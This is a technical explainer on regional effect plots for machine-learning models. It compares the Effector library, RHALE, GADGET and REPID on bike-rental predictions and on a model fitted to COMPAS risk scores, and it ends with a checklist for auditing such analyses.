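The first split lowers the average score from 0.47 to 0.34, which the library reports as a 28% drop. REPID and GADGET measure squared distances, and on that scale the same split removes about half the heterogeneity. Someone comparing 28% from one tool with 49% from another could easily mistakenly think the first analysis was less successful.

In the regional curves, rentals on working days peak at about 8 am and 5 pm. On days off, they rise from about 9 am to a single broad peak. Different pages of the documentation give different times for this peak, between noon and 4 pm.

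After the second level of splits, about a third of the squared heterogeneity remains. The score of 0.31 for working days in 2012 amounts to about 56 rentals, which is a lot for a quiet hour of the night but not much for the evening rush. The regional plots should therefore still show the ICE curves.

### Judging the splits on temperature and year

The split on temperature removes about 7% of the initial squared heterogeneity, and the split on year removes about 13%. With γ = 0.1, a second-level split must remove at least 4.9%, so both pass. With γ = 0.2, only the split on year passes. Pruning with a penalty of 0.05 per region would keep both splits.

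A split can pass a stopping rule and still be uninformative. Rentals were higher in 2012, and if they grew by the same proportion at every hour, the curves for the two years would have the same shape but different scales. Centring removes differences in height but not in scale, so the curves could still be far apart. The split on year may therefore reflect only that the system got busier. An analyst could check this by explaining the logarithm of the predictions, which turns proportional growth into a constant shift that centring removes. The split is also of little use for predicting later years, which belong to neither region.

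The temperature split has a more natural interpretation, because warm weather makes the midday peak on days off more pronounced. The library prints the threshold as 6.86, which is unlikely to be in degrees Celsius. The older notebook prints almost the same number and rescales temperature incorrectly. Correcting its arithmetic puts the threshold at about 14 degrees.

According to the neural network's documentation, temperature matters for sightseeing but not for commuting. The tree in the same documentation contradicts this, because it splits working days by temperature too, and according to the notebook, cold weather dampens the commuting peaks. Even a plausible explanation of a split needs to be checked against all the regional curves.

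Effector also tests whether each set of regions improves a description of the whole model. It adds up one curve per feature and calculates how much of the variance in the model's predictions the sum reproduces. Global curves alone reproduce 72.3%. Giving the hour its four regional curves raises this to 90.6%, and splitting the temperature curve by hour and humidity raises it to 92.0%. The remaining candidates fail:

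| Feature whose curve would be split | Split features | Gain alone | Gain after the accepted splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of day | Hour, year | 6.2 points | −4.8 points |
| Year | Hour, type of day | 2.7 points | −0.8 points |
| Humidity | Hour, temperature | 2.2 points | 0.2 points |
| Day of the week | Hour, temperature, year | 0.4 points | 0.2 points |

The top row shows why this test is useful. The hour's regional curves already include the interaction between hour and type of day, so splitting the curve for type of day probably counts it twice and makes the description worse. The default minimum gain of 1 point rejects the last two candidates.

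In GADGET's analysis of the same data, splitting by type of day and temperature removed only 3% of the heterogeneity for temperature. Here, with hour and humidity as split features, the accepted split of the temperature curve lowers the score from 0.22 to 0.19, a drop of about 25% on the squared scale. The models differ, but this larger drop makes it less likely that the interaction between hour and temperature goes in only one direction.

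Another problem with GADGET's version is that Herbinger and colleagues gave their random forest the number of casual riders as a feature, although casual riders are part of the count that the forest predicts. The hour's curve therefore shows how the prediction changes with the hour while the number of casual riders stays fixed. It mainly describes registered riders, so it is a poor guide to total demand on a sunny Sunday.

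### Do the regions hold up?

The split on type of day is very stable. It came first for boosted trees, neural networks and GADGET's random forest, and for PD, ALE and Shapley values. The second level of splits is less stable. On working days, the splits are on year for the boosted trees, but on temperature for the neural networks and GADGET's forest.

For the network, an older Effector example grows the tree on 3,476 test rows instead of training rows. The tree splits on the same features, and its average scores at the three levels are 0.43, 0.31 and 0.19, compared with 0.44, 0.32 and 0.21 on training data. This is good evidence that the regions don't depend on which rows are used. The held-out R² would be a stricter check, and the full resampling procedure would show how often the tree splits on year or temperature when the model is refitted.

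Summary lines need checking too. In the notebook, the derivative-based method splits days off by temperature but leaves working days undivided. The printed summary shows a 97% drop in heterogeneity at the second level, but this figure omits the working days, which make up 68% of the data and have a higher score (6.49) than the whole dataset (6.25). Including them reduces the drop to about 1%.

### What Effector offers

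*Effector* (Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues, 2024) compares the library of that name with six others that draw effect curves. None of the six offered regional effects, though one of them could group ICE curves by k-means clustering. Effector has five methods. PDP, ALE and SHAP-DP draw the familiar PD, ALE and Shapley curves, while d-PDP averages the slopes of the ICE curves. RHALE is a version of ALE that uses exact derivatives and sets the widths of its intervals automatically.

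The search works like REPID's, with a separate tree for each feature of interest. For numerical features, it tries thresholds on an evenly spaced grid. For categorical features, it separates one category from all the others, so five categories give five candidate splits instead of REPID's 15. This is faster, but a single split can't separate winter and autumn from spring and summer.

Since March 2025, the Effector library has by default chosen the best split for each region separately, according to its *Changelog*. An alternative setting applies the same split to every region at a given level, which gives tidier results when one feature matters everywhere.

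The main settings are the minimum drop in heterogeneity, the maximum depth, the smallest allowed region and the number of thresholds to try. In Effector's previous interface, a split had to reduce heterogeneity by at least 10%, and trees had at most two levels. Gkolemis and colleagues had suggested three levels, which gives up to eight regions per feature.

Version 0.6.0 can run the whole analysis with one command, which ranks the features, searches for regions, discards splits that add too little and writes the results to a web page. It accepts any model that turns a table of numbers into predictions. The 2024 paper announced plans for regions shared by several features, as in GADGET, but according to the current documentation, the software still searches for regions one feature at a time. Analysts who want shared regions can use mlr-org's R package.

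The paper's artificial example also shows why it is useful to test a tool on a case with a known answer. It uses the same formula as the running example, so after the split at x3 = 0 the centred ICE curves of x1 coincide and should score 0. The PD version gave scores of 0.28 and 0.29 instead. The standard deviation of x3 within each half of its range is 0.29, so that version probably didn't remove the differences in height between the curves before scoring them. The changelog lists fixes to the centring of regional PD plots in March and July 2025, which may concern the same fault.

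### Why derivatives are faster

RHALE's advantage is speed. *Fast and Accurate Regional Effect Plots for Automated Tabular Data Analysis* (Gkolemis, Dalamagas and colleagues, 2024) explains the source of this advantage and measures it.

Drawing ICE curves for 10,000 observations at 20 grid points requires 200,000 predictions. ALE requires 20,000, because it needs two predictions per observation, one at each edge of the interval that contains the observation. RHALE needs only the slope at each observation's actual value. For a neural network, automatic differentiation computes all the slopes in roughly the time it takes to make one prediction per observation.

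All the methods then reuse these results for every candidate border, so the saving comes in the first step and is largest when the model is slow.

Gkolemis and colleagues timed the methods on 10,000 observations with ten features, using networks of 3 to 20 layers. For the deepest network, the times per feature were:

| Method | Time per feature | Estimate for 20 features |
|---|---|---|
| RHALE | under 15 seconds | 4–5 minutes |
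| ALE | about 1 minute | about 20 minutes |
| PD | about 4 minutes | over an hour |

They also varied the number of observations from 1,000 to 100,000 with a five-layer network. On large datasets, RHALE was more than twice as fast as ALE and ten times as fast as PD, saving about 20 minutes and two hours respectively. They left out Shapley values because these took more than 30 minutes even for fairly light models and datasets.

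On the bike data, the difference in speed between PD and RHALE hardly matters. In the notebook, the search took 2.7 seconds with PD on 5,000 rows and 2.3 seconds with RHALE on all 13,903 training rows. Shapley values took three minutes for 500 rows.

RHALE also requires a model with useful derivatives. The predictions of boosted trees and random forests change in steps, so their slope is zero almost everywhere. For datasets with more than 10,000 observations, Effector recommends RHALE if the model is differentiable and ALE if it isn't. With less data, PD is a reasonable choice for any model.

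Gkolemis and colleagues also claim that RHALE is more accurate with correlated features. In their test, x1 and x3 are identical, the extreme case in which an ALE-based risk contains none of the interaction. RHALE therefore finds no regions, while PD splits at x3 = 0. This split correctly describes the formula, which differs on the two sides, although they count it as an error.

### Predicted reoffending: the COMPAS example

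A misleading average does little harm in the bike data. Herbinger and colleagues also applied GADGET to data that the news organisation ProPublica had collected about COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend.

The analysis covers 3,373 African-American and Caucasian defendants. The outcome is whether COMPAS rated the defendant's risk of violent reoffending as high or low, not whether the defendant later reoffended. A support vector machine predicts this rating from five features: age, number of prior crimes, whether the charge is a felony or a misdemeanour, ethnicity and gender. Herbinger and colleagues call ethnicity and gender "inadmissible" because they should not influence the assessment.

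The global PD curves look fairly harmless. Predicted risk falls with age. It rises steeply with the number of prior crimes up to ten, then declines slightly. The type of charge makes little difference. Predicted risk is slightly higher for African-American than for Caucasian defendants, and slightly higher for women than for men.

PINT detected interactions for all five features, so GADGET used each one as both a feature of interest and a split feature. With γ = 0.15 and a maximum depth of 3, GADGET split first on age, at about 32, and then on the number of prior crimes. Splitting the data into these four regions reduced the total heterogeneity by 86%.

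| Region | Difference by ethnicity and gender |
|---|---|
| Younger, fewer prior crimes | Larger |
| Younger, more prior crimes | Small |
| Older, fewer prior crimes | Small |
| Older, more prior crimes | Larger |

The global curves averaged the larger differences with the small ones. They also hid how age and prior crimes interact. Predicted risk tends to be high around age 20. It then falls very quickly for people with few prior crimes and is low by 32, but it falls only slowly for people with more than four.

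Herbinger and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned a bias that affects some defendants more than others. Measuring the effect of ethnicity on the probability scale could also produce part of this pattern. In two of the regions, age and prior crimes either both raise the prediction or both lower it, so the predicted probability is probably close to 0 or 1, where the same shift in log-odds changes it less. If ethnicity always added 1 to the log-odds, the scale on which logistic regression adds up effects, a probability of 50% would rise to 73%, but a probability of 2% would rise only to 5%. Repeating the analysis on the log-odds would show whether the effect of ethnicity still differs between the four regions.

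That distinction may not matter to a defendant. A shift from 50% to 73% is more likely to change the rating, whatever the scale, so the regional curves correctly identify who is most exposed. But the remedy could differ, because a constant shift on the log-odds scale is a problem with the whole model rather than with two subgroups.

### What a difference between groups means

The ethnicity curve compares predictions for the same people with only the ethnicity entry changed, so a difference shows that this model uses the entry. It doesn't show that ethnicity causes reoffending, which is not the outcome the model predicts. As Herbinger and colleagues point out, it also doesn't show how COMPAS works, because they explained a model fitted to COMPAS scores. If COMPAS uses information that is missing from the five features and differs between ethnic groups, the support vector machine can use ethnicity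 as a substitute for it.

Equal curves would not prove equal treatment. The PD curve for ethnicity holds the number of prior crimes fixed, so it leaves out any difference between ethnic groups that arises through that number, which may reflect how closely the police watched different neighbourhoods.

Whether a difference is unlawful depends on the applicable law, how judges used the score and what justification there was for it. A lawyer or an auditor can use a regional explanation to decide which groups to examine first.

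### A checklist for someone else's analysis

1. How well does the model predict new data? If possible, look for the error in each region.
2. Which local explanation did the analyst use? If features are correlated, ask whether ALE gives the same regions as PD.
3. How much heterogeneity was there before and after the splits? Ask for both numbers, for every feature, and check whether the scale is squared.
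4. How many observations are in each region, and are they spread over the whole curve? A region with 50 observations may have only two or three in the part that matters.
5. Did the analyst measure the heterogeneity on data that neither the model nor the tree had used?
6. Do the regions return when the data sample or the model changes?
7. Did the analyst choose the subgroups before or after seeing the results?

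The last item matters because a search picks the groups that differ most in the sample, and part of that difference is usually due to chance. If an analyst tests 20 unrelated subgroups at the 5% level when there is no real difference, the probability that at least one looks significant is 64%. A subgroup found by the search therefore needs a test on fresh data, while one named in advance, such as "women over 60", can be tested on the existing data.

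Here is how the two main examples do:

| Item | Bike rentals (boosted trees) | COMPAS (GADGET) |
|---|---|---|
| Model fit | R² of 0.960, on training rows | Compared with other models, but no figure given |
| Local explanation | Centred ICE curves | Centred ICE curves, with similar results from Shapley values |
| Heterogeneity | 0.47 before, 0.26 after | 86% removed in total |
| Smallest region | 767 of 5,000 | Not given |
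| Held-out check | Only for a different model | None; the analysis used all the data |
| Stability | First split very stable, second level less so | Not tested |
| Choice of subgroups | By the search | By the search |

The missing checks matter much more for COMPAS than for the bike data, because the conclusion about defendants depends on one fitted model and could affect how people judge a real tool. The conclusion about the bikes agrees with several other models and with common sense.

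### Evidence from users

A regional explanation can pass all these checks and still not help its reader. Only experiments with readers can show whether it does, and neither of the 2024 papers about Effector and regional RHALE includes such an experiment.

The closest evidence comes from the MUSE and CALM experiments, in which people did better with regional explanations than with the alternatives. Neither experiment tested regional curves as an explanation of a separate black box, because MUSE explains a classifier with rules and CALM is itself the prediction model.

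A direct test would give some people the global curve for the hour, others the regional curves and others the full set of ICE curves. Everyone would then predict what the model does for particular hours and say how sure they are. Some of the questions should cover regions with a lot of remaining heterogeneity, such as working days in 2012. Readers of a neat regional curve may be overconfident there, and a test that used only regions with little heterogeneity would miss this.
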